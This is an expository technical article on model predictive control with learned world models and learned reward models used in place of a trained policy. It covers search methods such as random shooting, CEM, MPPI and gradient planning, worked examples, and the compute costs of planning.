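# Model predictive control with learned dynamics and learned rewards, used in place of a trained policy

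## Acting by planning instead of by a trained policy

Model predictive control (MPC) chooses actions by predicting their results. At each decision, the controller uses a model of the system to predict the results of many sequences of actions, scores the predictions, carries out the start of the best sequence, and plans again from the system's new state. Engineers put the first such controllers into oil refineries and power plants in the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers have since built versions that use neural networks to both predict the results and score them. Such an agent can act without a trained policy, the network that most reinforcement learning is meant to produce.

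### States, rewards and the models

Suppose a robot has to reach an object on a platform without falling off the edge. The *state* at any moment consists of where the robot is, which way it faces, and where the object is. At each time step the robot takes an *action*, such as driving forward a little or turning left, and the state changes. A *reward* is a number that scores the step, positive for reaching the object and negative for going over the edge. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over time, usually discounted so that a reward $k$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ slightly below 1. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning for finding behaviour with a high expected return. The robot's camera gives it only an *observation*, which may leave out part of the state, such as the location of an object behind the robot.

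In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) built a simulated version of this problem. Their agent moves around an arena with no walls and has to eat three apples by getting close to them. One apple sits behind a gate, which opens when the agent steps on a button. The agent sees a first-person colour image of 96 by 72 pixels, and each action is two continuous numbers, one for moving forward or back and one for turning. An attempt ends when the agent falls off, when it eats the apple behind the gate, or after 900 steps.

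A *policy* is a function, usually a trained network, that maps the current situation directly to an action. It can be trained by trial and error, which makes actions followed by high returns more likely, or by copying demonstrations.

A *dynamics model* predicts the next state from the current state and an action. It learns from recorded sequences of states and actions, which nobody has to label as good or bad. Rahtz and colleagues paid 20 contractors to steer around the arena for eight hours each, which produced about 15,000 recordings. They told the contractors to explore and not just eat apples, so that the model would cover the whole arena.

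When the input is a camera image, most planners first use a network called an *encoder* to compress it into a *latent state*, a short list of numbers that summarises the current observation and often earlier ones. An encoder and a dynamics model together make up a *world model*.

A *reward model* scores predicted states or transitions by how desirable they are. Training it requires scored examples. The scores can come from the environment, as when a game reports points, or from a person. In the apple arena, a contractor watched short clips and used the mouse to draw a curve over each one, between −1 and 1, showing how well things were going at each moment. This took about ten hours of human work, compared with 160 for the dynamics data.

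A reward model differs from a *value function*, which estimates the total reward that will follow a given state. Suppose the agent is rewarded only for eating apples. Stepping on the button that opens the gate then earns nothing, so a correct reward model predicts zero, but the value is high because the third apple is now within reach. Unlike the reward, the value also depends on how the agent will behave afterwards.

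All of these networks are fitted to data and can go wrong under *distribution shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those met in use. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) deliberately created such a shift in a two-dimensional navigation task. The agent starts near the goal during training but in the opposite corner during the test, next to a trap it would rarely have met before. A shift can also affect only one part of a world model. In *AdaJEPA*, Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026) point out that new lighting or a new background can cause errors in the encoder, while a change in friction or mass can make the dynamics predictions wrong even if the encoder still represents the image correctly.

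### Three designs

The most familiar way to make a robot competent is to train a policy network on the rewards the robot collects as it acts in the world. Rahtz and colleagues used an agent of this type as a baseline. They trained it with R2D2, an algorithm that learns no dynamics model, and gave it +1 for each apple it ate and −1 for each fall. It learned to eat all three apples, but even in the best case it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. That many falls is acceptable in a simulator but would be ruinous for a real robot.

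Another option is to train the policy inside a learned model and then deploy it. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019) did this in *Dream to Control* with an agent named Dreamer. Training starts from a latent state taken from stored experience. The policy picks an action, the dynamics model predicts the next latent state, and the reward model scores it. This repeats for a fixed number of steps, producing a predicted sequence of states called a *rollout*. A value function estimates the reward that would come after the last predicted step. Because all these components are neural networks, the training procedure can compute how the estimated value depends on the predicted states and how those depend on the actions, then change the policy to raise the value. When deployed, Dreamer encodes its observations and the policy outputs an action without any search.

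Dreamer still collected new data from the environment as it learned, but a later version, Dreamer 4, did not. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it to play the video game Minecraft from a fixed set of recordings. They first trained the world model on video, then fitted a policy and a reward model to the actions and rewards in the recordings, and finally improved the policy by reinforcement learning on rollouts from the world model. During that last phase, they penalised the policy for moving away from a frozen earlier copy of it.

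A planner keeps the world model and the reward model and drops the policy. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, built one named PlaNet. At every step it encodes the recent observations, predicts where a large number of action sequences would lead, adds up the predicted rewards along each, and refines its search towards the better ones. Reddy and colleagues wrote the problem that their own planner solves roughly as follows:

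$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_H}\ \hat R(\hat s_0,a_0)+\hat R(\hat s_1,a_1)+\dots+\hat R(\hat s_H,a_H)$$

Here $\hat s_0$ is the current state, $\hat s_k$ is the dynamics model's prediction of the state after $k$ actions, $\hat R$ is the reward model, and $H$ is the planning horizon, the number of steps the controller predicts ahead. The controller carries out $a_0$ (some versions carry out more of the sequence) and solves the problem again from the new state. A sequence that drives the robot on the platform straight at the object and over the edge should get a low total, and one that curves around should get a higher total, if both models are accurate near the edge.

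PlaNet and the first Dreamer are useful to compare because they use the same type of world model. PlaNet searches through the model every time it acts, while Dreamer uses it in advance to train a network that then acts quickly.

The safety benefit of avoiding those 900 falls comes from the learned model, whether the agent uses it to plan or to train a policy, since a policy can also practice inside the model. Reddy and colleagues say that any reinforcement-learning algorithm could in principle train the final agent, and that they chose a planner because their method had already produced a dynamics model. Any advantage specific to planning must appear when the agent acts or when someone wants to change what it does.

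### What "without a trained policy" means

These agents have no policy network, which would take in the situation and output an action. Hafner and colleagues write of PlaNet, "we do not use a policy or value network". The agents' encoder, dynamics model and reward model are still trained networks, and in the apple arena they took 170 hours of human work.

In reinforcement-learning theory, "policy" can also mean any rule for picking actions, and a planner is a policy in this wider sense. Reddy and colleagues write their planner as $\pi_{\text{mpc}}(a\mid s)$, with the usual symbol for a policy. The planner computes each action when it is needed, rather than using a network trained to output actions directly.

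An agent that acts by planning can keep training its models after it starts acting. Reddy and colleagues finish training their models before they deploy the planner, but PlaNet alternates between training and acting. It starts with a few episodes of random actions, fits its models, plans with them to gather another episode, and fits them again. Wang and colleagues go further and adjust the world model during deployment. After each stretch of executed actions, they compare what the model predicted with what the camera then showed.

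Many systems fall between a pure planner and a trained policy. The most common addition is a learned value function $\hat V$, which addresses the planner's biggest structural weakness, its limited horizon. If a planner looks 50 steps ahead and the only reward lies 200 steps away, all its candidate plans score the same. The controller can add $\hat V(\hat s_{H+1})$ to the sum above to estimate the reward past the horizon. Dreamer uses its value function for the same purpose while training its policy, and *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, credits it with reducing the short-sightedness of fixed-horizon planning.

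A planner can also use a policy to propose some of the action sequences. The search scores these alongside others and makes the final choice. TD-MPC2, a 2024 planner by Hansen and colleagues, uses both kinds of help. *Dream and Search to Control* (2020) instead starts with Dreamer's policy and value function and adds a search in latent space. These hybrids contain a trained policy, so their successes are weaker evidence for planning alone than they may seem.

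### From refineries to learned rewards

*A survey of industrial model predictive control technology* (Qin and Badgwell, 2003) traces model predictive control to the 1960s. Propoi described a controller with a moving horizon in 1963, and a 1967 textbook by Lee and Markus described the full loop of measuring the state, computing a plan very quickly, using the first portion for a short time, and measuring again. Engineers at Shell Oil first applied their own version in 1973 and later named it dynamic matrix control. Richalet and colleagues published the first description of applications in 1976, including a steam generator in a power plant and a PVC factory.

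The process industries wanted this because a plant often makes the most money when it runs at several of its limits at once. Control theory at the time, which grew out of Kalman's work in the early 1960s, generally left such limits out. MPC included them in the planning problem, so the controller could predict a violation and avoid it, much as a robot would when its object lies close to the edge.

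In a loose sense, MPC used learned dynamics from the start. Deriving a model of a refinery unit from physics and chemistry was usually too expensive to justify, so the engineers who built these early controllers ran tests on the plant and fitted a simple linear model to the results. They wrote the objective by hand, typically as a penalty on the squared distance between the predicted output and its target.

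Shell's early controller also shows that a planner can be almost the same as a fixed rule. With a linear model, a squared penalty and no limits, the best plan has an exact formula. Engineers could do the hard part of the calculation beforehand and store only the row of numbers that gives the next move. When Prett and Gillette added limits to the method, the controller had to redo the calculation as it ran.

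*Model predictive control* (García, Prett and Morari, 1989) surveyed the theory and practice of the field in the journal *Automatica*, and machine-learning papers still cite it when they introduce the method. Neural networks made it possible to learn the dynamics of much messier systems. According to Hafner and colleagues, though, most planners with learned dynamics before PlaNet worked on simple low-dimensional problems, and their designers typically gave them the true state and the reward function. In 2018, PlaNet learned from images, and it also learned a reward model from the rewards that the simulator returned.

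A year later, Reddy and colleagues changed the source of the reward with ReQueST, a method that trains a reward model on a user's judgements of imagined behaviour. Programs simulated the users, labelling each transition according to a known reward function. Rahtz and colleagues used real people instead in 2022, but they also had to supplement the learned score with a hand-written bonus for eating an apple.

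### What its users claim for it

Rahtz and colleagues say they use MPC for its simplicity, because the agent needs no more training once the dynamics and reward models are complete. But the controller must then run a search whenever it acts, which a trained policy would make unnecessary. Hafner and colleagues see a potential advantage in this, since a planner might improve with more computing time alone. A robot that has to react within a few milliseconds doesn't have that extra time.

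The claim with the most practical appeal is that a planner can take on a new task if someone changes only the reward. A dynamics model predicts what happens regardless of the goal, so in principle a robot that learned to reach an object could use the same model to park in a corner. Reddy and colleagues argue that this helps with safety, because gathering data for the dynamics model may involve visiting some unsafe states, but the designers need to do it only once and can reuse the model for any number of later tasks. The world models that Wang and colleagues use train on data without rewards. The user supplies a picture of the goal at test time, and the planner minimises the distance to it in latent space, so no learned reward model is needed. Reusing a model this way depends on whether its training data covers the states involved in the new task. If the data includes no driving in the corner,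 the model's predictions there are guesses.

Planning with a learned model is also said to let people inspect the predicted consequences before the agent acts. ReQueST shows users imagined behaviour that the current reward model scores very high or very low, and they can keep correcting the reward model until they are satisfied. Reddy and colleagues call this a safer way to debug a reward model than deploying the agent. But users inspect only a sample of behaviour before deployment, and don't check each plan as the robot runs. PlaNet plans in latent space because that is faster than predicting images, so a person would need a further network to turn its predictions into images.

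Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, make the broadest claim, that a planner can avoid unsafe states during deployment because it uses the dynamics model to predict the effects of its actions. This works if the model is accurate. Wang and colleagues write that when the predictions are inaccurate, the search optimises the wrong objective, and a plan that looks good in the model can fail in the real system.

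## How the controller chooses each action

The agent in the apple arena makes a new plan every 50 steps, a little under a second of game time. Each time, it predicts the outcomes of 128 action sequences and carries out the start of the one that scores best. Other planners search differently or use another kind of score, but almost all repeat the same loop.

### One decision, step by step

The controller first needs a summary of its current situation. A single camera image doesn't show an apple behind the agent, so Rahtz and colleagues' encoder compresses every image since the start of the attempt into one latent state. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) describes DROPJ, a planner that drives a car in a video game. DROPJ's encoder compresses only the latest image, and a second network keeps a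 memory of the earlier ones, which it updates after every action.

The controller then generates candidate plans. In the apple arena, these are 128 random action sequences, each 100 steps long. In each sequence, the agent turns left or right for a random number of steps and drives straight for the rest.

Next, the dynamics model rolls out each plan from the current latent state, predicting each state from the one before. No new camera image comes in during the rollout, so an error in an early prediction carries over into all later ones.

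The reward model scores every predicted state. The apple arena's reward model was trained on images, so a decoder network first turns each latent state back into an image. PlaNet and DROPJ score the latent states directly.

The controller adds up the scores along each plan, usually discounting later ones. Rahtz and colleagues use a discount of 0.99, so the score at the hundredth step counts about 37% as much as the score at the first. The controller picks the plan with the highest total, carries out its first 50 actions and plans again.

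In symbols, let $E$ be the encoder, $\hat f$ the dynamics model, $\hat R$ the reward model, and $o_1,\dots,o_t$ the observations so far. The predicted states are

$$\hat s_0=E(o_1,\dots,o_t),\qquad \hat s_k=\hat f(\hat s_{k-1},a_{k-1}),$$

and the controller looks for the plan that maximises

$$J(a_0,\dots,a_{H-1})=\sum_{k=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,k-1}\,\hat R(\hat s_k).$$

This is almost the objective that Reddy and colleagues use. They leave out the discount, and they score each state together with the action taken in it, while this version scores the state that the action leads to. The whole loop is short:

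```
repeat until the task ends:
    s0 = encode(all observations so far)
    propose candidate plans, each with H actions
    for each plan:
        s = s0, total = 0
        for k = 1 to H:
            s = dynamics(s, k-th action of the plan)
            total = total + discount^(k-1) * reward(s)
    choose a plan using the totals
    carry out its first m actions, recording what the agent observes
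```

The number $m$ can be anything from 1 to $H$. With $m=1$ the controller uses every new observation as soon as it arrives. A larger $m$ saves computing time because the controller plans less often, but it can't react to surprises until it next plans.

### A small example

An agent stands on a line at position 0 and should stop at position 4. At each step it can take the action −1, 0, 1 or 2. In reality the action adds to the position, so $x'=x+a$, but the learned dynamics model underestimates every move and predicts $x'=x+0.8a$. The reward model is $-|x-4|$, which is zero at position 4 and falls by 1 for every unit of distance from it. The horizon is 3, and there is no discount.

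Three steps with four possible actions give 64 plans, few enough for the controller to score them all. The best is (2, 2, 1). The model predicts positions 1.6, 3.2 and 4, which score −2.4, −0.8 and 0, for a total of −3.2. The plan (2, 2, 2) scores −4 because the model predicts an overshoot to 4.8.

If the agent carries out the whole plan without replanning, it moves to 2, then 4, then 5, which is one unit too far. If it replans after every step, it observes after the first action that it is at 2, not the predicted 1.6, and plans from there. The second action takes it to 4, where the best plan is to stay.

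Now suppose the reward model is also wrong. The agent should still stop at 4, and position 5 is a hazard, but the reward model is $-|x-5|$, which peaks at the hazard. The table shows the result for each reward model when the agent replans after every step.

| Peak of the reward model | Position | Best plan | Predicted next position | Actual next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | (2, 2, 1) | 1.6 | 2 |
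| 4 | 2 | (2, 1, 0), tied with three others that start with 2 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | (0, 0, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0 | (2, 2, 2) | 1.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | (2, 2, 0) | 3.6 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | (1, 0, 0) | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | (0, 0, 0) | 5 | 5 |

With the peak at 5, the agent goes straight to the hazard and stays there. Replanning makes the outcome worse here. If the agent had carried out its first plan, (2, 2, 2), without replanning, the error in the dynamics model would have taken it from 4 to 6, past the hazard.

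Replanning helps with the dynamics error because each observation replaces a predicted position with the real one. The observation doesn't show whether that position is good, so the reward error remains until someone supplies new scores.

The dynamics model doesn't improve either. At the end it still predicts 0.8 units of movement per unit of action, and the agent succeeds because the predicted direction is correct. If the model predicted $x'=x-0.8a$, the agent would choose −1 at every step and move further from its target, however often it replanned.

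### Random shooting

The controller can score every plan when there are only 64. With the same four actions and a horizon of 100, there are more than $10^{60}$ plans, and an agent that can turn by any amount has infinitely many. The controller therefore has to search, and most planners use one of four methods.

The simplest is *random shooting*, which Rahtz and colleagues and Kazantzidis and colleagues both use. The controller draws $N$ plans $A^1,\dots,A^N$ from a fixed distribution and takes the best one:

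$$A^*=\arg\max_{A^n} J(A^n).$$

The scores of earlier plans don't affect which plans come next, so the method has no update rule. It works with any actions and any score, and the controller can evaluate all the plans in parallel.

Random sampling works well only if good plans are common among the samples. If each of a plan's 100 actions were chosen independently at random, the agent would mostly jitter around its starting point. Designers avoid this by restricting the plans to sensible shapes. In the apple arena, each plan turns in one direction for 0 to 100 steps and then drives straight. There are only about 200 such plans, so 128 random draws cover nearly half of them. With this restriction, the agent can't plan a curved path around an obstacle, but it can follow one by replanning along the way.

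### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) uses the scores of one batch of plans to decide where to look next. It keeps a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$ for the action at each step of the plan. In each iteration it samples a batch of plans from these normal distributions, scores them, and keeps the best $K$, often called the elites. It then refits the distributions to them:

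$$\mu\leftarrow\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}A^i,\qquad \sigma^2\leftarrow\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}(A^i-\mu)^2.$$

The controller samples the next batch near the previous elites, and the standard deviation usually shrinks as the elites become more alike. After a fixed number of iterations, the controller uses the mean as its plan.

PlaNet searches this way. Hafner and colleagues chose CEM because it was robust and had solved all their tasks when given the true dynamics. Their world model is partly random, so the same plan can lead to different predicted futures. They sample only one future per plan and use the saved computation to try more plans. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies several published world models whose standard planner is also CEM, usually with 300 plans per iteration, 30 elites and 30 iterations.

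CEM needs only the score of each plan, so, like random shooting, it works even when the score has sudden jumps. It suits problems with continuous actions and too many steps for unguided sampling.

However, the mean of the elites can be a bad plan even when each elite is good. If there is a hole in the platform between the robot and its object, and half of the elites pass it on the left and half on the right, their mean goes straight into the hole. More iterations can fix this, because samples close to the mean then score badly and the elites tend to come from one side.

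### Model predictive path integral control

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) also samples plans around a mean, but plans with higher scores count for more when it updates the mean. Hansen, Wang and Su (2022), in *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control*, use a version that first keeps the best $K$ plans, as CEM does. Each of them gets a weight that grows exponentially with its score:

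$$w_i=e^{\tau J(A^i)},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\frac{\sum_i w_iA^i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad \sigma^2\leftarrow\frac{\sum_i w_i(A^i-\mu)^2}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The constant $\tau$ sets how much more weight better plans get. Suppose three plans have scores of −3, −4 and −6, and their first actions are 2.0, 1.6 and 0.6. CEM would average the three actions equally and get 1.4. With $\tau=1$, MPPI gives the plans relative weights of 1, 0.37 and 0.05 and gets 1.85, much closer to the best plan's action. With $\tau=0$, all the weights are equal and this version of MPPI becomes CEM. With a very large $\tau$, the result is almost the same as the best plan's action.

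MPPI therefore suits the same problems as CEM, and the choice between them depends mostly on how far to trust small differences in score. If the models are noisy, the top plan may rank first because of an error, and a small $\tau$ reduces reliance on that plan by spreading the weight over more plans.

Hansen and colleagues found that the standard deviation shrank at very different speeds across tasks, and that the search could get stuck at a poor plan once the standard deviation was small. They therefore set a minimum for it, which they lower gradually during training. Their planner, TD-MPC, also adds some plans from a learned policy to each batch, and these affect the mean only if they are among the best $K$. TD-MPC's successor, TD-MPC2, still searches with MPPI, according to *Dream-MPC* (2026), and predicts in a latent state of 512 numbers.

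### Gradient ascent through both models

Neural networks are *differentiable*, which means that a program can compute how a small change in the input would change the output. A planner can apply this to the dynamics model and the reward model together. It starts with one plan, computes how the predicted total would change with each action, and moves every action a little in the direction that raises the total:

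$$A\leftarrow A+\eta\,\nabla_A J(A),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. It repeats this many times.

In the example of the agent on a line, suppose that actions can take any value between −1 and 2 and that the search starts from the plan (0, 0, 0). Raising the first action by a small $\delta$ moves all three predicted positions $0.8\delta$ closer to 4, so the total rises by $2.4\delta$. Raising the second action affects only the last two positions and adds $1.6\delta$, and raising the third adds $0.8\delta$. The gradient is therefore (2.4, 1.6, 0.8). With $\eta=0.5$, the plan becomes (1.2, 0.8, 0.4), and the predicted total rises from −12 to about −7.5 in one update.

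A planner can use a gradient to improve every action in a plan at once, whereas scoring a random sample only measures how good that one plan is. This matters most when plans are long or a robot has many joints. Reddy and colleagues search with gradients when their agent acts, using Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step size for each number separately. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) also uses Adam, starting from random actions.

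Planning with gradients requires continuous actions and a score that changes smoothly with the predicted state. In the apple arena, the score doesn't change smoothly. The contractors' scores depend on how close the agent is to an apple, so an agent that maximised them would walk up to an apple and stand there. To make it eat the apple, Rahtz and colleagues add 100 points when the predicted reward reaches 0.7 and then drops to 0.1 or less within 15 steps, as it does when an apple vanishes. A small change to the plan usually doesn't change this bonus, so its gradient is usually zero and doesn't show how to improve the plan. Rahtz and colleagues say this is why they sample plans instead. They did use gradients through the same two models when they only needed clips with a very high or low learned reward to show to contractors.

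A reward model can learn from labels without this problem. In Reddy and colleagues' experiments, simulated users label each transition good, unsafe or neutral. The reward model outputs a probability for each label and uses the probabilities as weights to average fixed rewards, which are 1, −10 and 0 in the navigation task. A transition with an 80% chance of being good and a 20% chance of being unsafe scores $0.8-2=-1.2$, and the score changes smoothly with the probabilities.

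Even when the score is smooth, gradient ascent can end at a poor plan, because it improves a single plan only until it reaches a nearby local maximum. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that learned world models create many poor local maxima, as well as flat regions, because the models aren't trained to have gradients that are useful for planning. They also found that gradient planners can be especially prone to exploiting errors in the model.

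### Starting from the previous plan

When the controller replans after every step, most of the last plan is still relevant. A *warm start* begins the new search from that plan, with the action just taken removed, the others moved one step earlier, and a new one added at the end.

In the example, the agent's first plan was (2, 2, 1). After one step, a warm start gives (2, 1, 0) if the new action is 0. This is one of the best plans from position 2, so the search can't improve on it. After the next step, the warm start is (1, 0, 0), but the agent is at 4, further along than the model predicted, and the best plan is (0, 0, 0). If the search only tried small changes, it could take a while to find this plan.

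A search that begins from the last plan can get stuck near it. Hansen and colleagues therefore shift the previous mean but begin each search with a large standard deviation, so that it also samples plans far from the old one. In PlaNet, Hafner and colleagues skip the warm start and reset the mean to zero and the standard deviation to one at every decision. This takes extra iterations, but it keeps a bad plan from affecting the next one.

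### How far ahead to plan

The horizon should be long enough for good and bad plans to receive different scores. In a navigation task, Reddy and colleagues used a horizon of 500 steps. The agent moves at most 0.01 per step in a square with sides of length 1, so crossing between opposite corners takes at least 141 steps.

In their car-racing game they used a horizon of 50. A likely reason for the shorter horizon is that the dynamics model was less accurate. For the navigation task they wrote the movement rule by hand, so long predictions stay accurate on average. The racing game needed a network that learned from images, and its errors build up with each step. For the agent on a line, for example, the predicted position under the plan (2, 2, 1) is wrong by 0.4 after one step, 0.8 after two and 1.0 after three. A longer horizon also gives the search more actions to choose, which makes good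 plans harder to find.

A planner can look further ahead with the same number of predictions if each prediction covers more time. PlaNet repeats each action several times before choosing another. The world models that Tian and colleagues study predict one state for every block of five actions, so five predictions cover 25 actions. The planner then has no predictions of what happens within a block, such as a brief collision.

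The best horizon can also change as the model improves. Hansen and colleagues plan only one step ahead early in training, because an untrained model's longer predictions would be useless, and gradually lengthen the horizon.

### Adding a value at the end

When the planner adds a learned value function $\hat V$ for the reward past the horizon, the objective becomes

$$J=\sum_{k=1}^{H}\gamma^{\,k-1}\hat R(\hat s_k)+\gamma^{H}\hat V(\hat s_H).$$

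Hansen and colleagues give the example of a simulated humanoid that has to run. Planning a short way ahead can find the exact joint movements, while the value function estimates which direction of running leads to more reward later.

Their value function $\hat Q(s,a)$ takes the action as well as the state. They train it on recorded transitions, in which the agent took action $a$ in state $s$, received reward $r$ and arrived in state $s'$. The network adjusts its estimate towards

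$$r+\gamma\,\hat Q(s',\pi(s')),$$

the reward the agent received plus the network's own discounted estimate of what comes next. Researchers call this *temporal-difference learning*. It lets information about a distant reward spread backwards from one state to the one before it, so the planner never has to predict the whole way there.

The function $\pi$ in this formula is a trained policy that quickly guesses a good action. The network learns the value of following this policy because learning the value of acting by planning would require a full search for every training example. The number at the end of each plan therefore estimates how well the policy would do from there, which may be worse than what the planner could achieve.

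The value function is also a learned model that can be wrong. If it overestimates a state's value, plans that end there score too high, and the search will favor them. With a short horizon, the value can make up most of a plan's total score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts TD-MPC2, which uses the same combination, among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists its robustness and its reliability in deployment as open problems.

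### What the score measures

A learned reward scores individual moments, and what those scores mean depends on the training data. In the apple arena, a person drew the training scores. DROPJ learns from people's choices between pairs of clips, while PlaNet and TD-MPC learn from scores provided by the simulator. The search uses all of these rewards in the same way, but only the apple arena and DROPJ test whether a machine can plan with a reward learned from people.

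A learned value depends on rewards for its information about what is desirable. Hansen and colleagues fit theirs to the same rewards as their reward model, so if those rewards are wrong, the value will be wrong in the same way beyond the planning horizon.

Planners that aim for a goal picture need neither a reward model nor a value function. If $z_{\text{goal}}$ is the latent state of that picture, they look for the plan with the smallest

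$$\lVert \hat s_H-z_{\text{goal}}\rVert^2,$$

the squared distance between the last predicted state and the goal. Agrawal and colleagues and Tian and colleagues both use scores of this kind. All the searches above work with them, since minimising a distance is the same as maximising its negative.

This distance is learned, because it depends on what the encoder represents. But the encoder wasn't trained to distinguish which differences matter for the task. Agrawal and colleagues use one that was trained on images in general and keep it fixed. If a robot arm has to move a small cube, an image with the arm in the right place and the cube in the wrong one might be closer to the goal image than it should be.

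A goal picture also can't easily show what to avoid. The formula above scores only the final state, so a plan that goes through a hazard gets the same score as one that goes around it if both end in the same place. Agrawal and colleagues use a variant that also scores the states along the way, but only by how close they are to the goal. A reward model can give the hazard its own negative score if somebody has labelled examples of it.

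## What planning at every step costs to compute

To choose an action, a trained policy usually runs one network once, while a planner runs its dynamics model hundreds or thousands of times. Planning can take a tenth of a second or less with a small model on a fast graphics processor (GPU), but a single plan has taken four minutes with a model that generates video.

### Counting the predictions

Suppose the search considers $N$ candidate plans in each iteration, runs for $I$ iterations and looks $H$ steps ahead. It then needs $N\times I\times H$ predictions, with $I=1$ for random shooting. If $c_f$ is the cost of one prediction, $c_R$ the cost of scoring it and $C_E$ the cost of encoding the observations, one plan costs

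$$C_{\text{plan}}=C_E+N\,I\,H\,(c_f+c_R).$$

A controller that carries out $m$ actions from each plan uses $C_{\text{plan}}/m$ computation per action. A policy that chooses one action at a time uses $C_E+c_\pi$, where $c_\pi$ is the computation needed to run the policy network once. Adding a value function at the end of each plan takes little extra computation, because the planner evaluates it once per candidate rather than at every step. Gradient planners use roughly three times as much computation per prediction because they also backpropagate through the models, but they usually need far fewer candidates.

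The table applies the formula to four planners. One is the random search from the apple arena. Another is the CEM planner released with DINO-WM and LeWM, two of the world models that Tian and colleagues tested. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes the other two. V-JEPA 2-AC moves a robot arm towards a goal picture, and the fourth planner runs a similar search through Cosmos, a model that generates video.

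| Planner | Candidates | Iterations | Horizon | Predictions per plan | Actions per plan | Predictions per action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple arena | 128 | 1 | 100 | 12,800 | 50 | 256 |
| DINO-WM and LeWM, released planner | 300 | 30 | 5 | 45,000 | 25 | 1,800 |
| V-JEPA 2-AC | 800 | 10 | 1 | 8,000 | 1 | 8,000 |
| Cosmos | 80 | 10 | 1 | 800 | 1 | 800 |

The second row assumes that the agent carries out all five blocks of five actions, as it did when Tian and colleagues tested single searches. If it carried out only the first block before replanning, it would need 9,000 predictions per action.

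*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) uses an even larger search in one of its navigation tasks, where MPPI with 2,000 samples and a horizon of 96 makes 192,000 predictions per round of sampling. Its dynamics model has only 1.3 million parameters, which helps keep the computation manageable. The compute needed for each prediction can matter more than the number of predictions. Cosmos has the smallest search in the table but was by far the slowest of the four per action.

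### Measured times

In the apple arena, a 900-step attempt is about 15 seconds of play. Rahtz and colleagues needed about 15 minutes to run one, 60 times slower than real time, even with the rollouts spread over 50 CPU machines. An attempt contains 18 plans, so each plan took about 50 seconds.

Much of this time probably went into producing images. The network that predicts the next latent state has 4 million parameters, while the decoder that turns the state into an image has 28 million and applies many of them at every point in the image. The planner runs both networks 12,800 times per plan. It could skip the decoder if the reward model scored latent states, as PlaNet's does. GPUs would also have been much faster than CPUs, so these 15 minutes are a poor guide to how long the method would take today.

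*V-JEPA 2* reports planning times on a single Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU. Choosing one action took 16 seconds with V-JEPA 2-AC and 4 minutes with Cosmos, even though the Cosmos search tried only a tenth as many plans. That works out to 2 milliseconds per prediction for V-JEPA 2-AC and 300 for Cosmos. Picking up an object and putting it down elsewhere took up to 18 actions, and computing 18 actions takes about five minutes with V-JEPA 2-AC and more than an hour with Cosmos.

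A planner can also be quicker than a policy. *Back on Track* (Crosby, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that takes over when a robot's trained policy stops making progress. On an RTX 5090, a newer GPU, one plan took 108 milliseconds and one policy query took 180. The policy was slower than the single pass in the formula because it was a diffusion policy, which starts from random numbers and refines them into actions over several passes. The planner also queries the policy for a first guess, so each intervention takes 288 milliseconds in total and produces four actions, or 72 milliseconds per action.

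Crosby and colleagues' measurements also show which parts of the formula cost the most time. Their world model needed 9.5 milliseconds to predict one plan 16 steps ahead, and 44.2 milliseconds to predict 256 such plans side by side. That is 256 times the work in less than five times the time. A GPU can process the candidates together because they don't depend on each other. Each step of a rollout has to wait for the one before, however, and each iteration of CEM needs the scores from the last. The waiting time is therefore closer to

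$$T\approx T_E+I\times H\times t(N),$$

where $T_E$ is the time for encoding and $t(N)$, the time to advance $N$ candidates by one step, grows slowly until the GPU is full. A designer who wants faster reactions should usually cut iterations or horizon before candidates. Cutting candidates saves energy and hardware more reliably than it saves time.

### Making predictions cheaper

The largest speedups have come from predicting less detail. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec et al., 2026) introduced LeWM, a model with 15 million parameters that compresses each image into one short vector. DINO-WM uses a large pretrained encoder and keeps separate features for many patches of the image. LeWM represents an observation with about 200 times fewer tokens (the vectors a transformer processes), and *LeWorldModel* reported that it planned up to 48 times faster. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning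 with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Dubost et al., 2026) measured LeWM as about 75 times faster when both models had the same large search budget.

A smaller latent state can make the planner's score less useful. DINO-WM and LeWM both score a plan by its latent distance to a goal image. Hu and colleagues checked whether the latent distance between images correlated with how different the situations in them really were. In Cube, a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the correlation was 0.46 for DINO-WM and 0.00 for LeWM. A separate network could still recover most of the relevant facts, such as the cube's position, from LeWM's latent state, but these facts had little influence on the distance that the planner was minimising.

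Hu and colleagues recovered part of this loss by adding a training term that makes latent distances follow real ones, without changing the planning time. In Two-Room, a navigation task, the term raised LeWM's average success rate from 82.5% to 92.7%, though DINO-WM still did better, at 98.2%. The extra training needs true positions, which a simulator can supply but ordinary videos can't.

### Searching less

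Fewer candidates and iterations reduce computation proportionally, but how much they lower the success rate depends on the task. Hu and colleagues ran LeWM with five search budgets. In Push-T, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, success fell from 86% with the largest budget to 25% with the smallest. In Cube, it stayed between 67% and 69% with the three largest budgets and was 55% with the smallest, so a designer has to measure the effect for each task. Larger searches aren't reliably better. Tian and colleagues found no significant gain from tripling the candidates or doubling the iterations, and some searches ended with worse plans the longer they ran.

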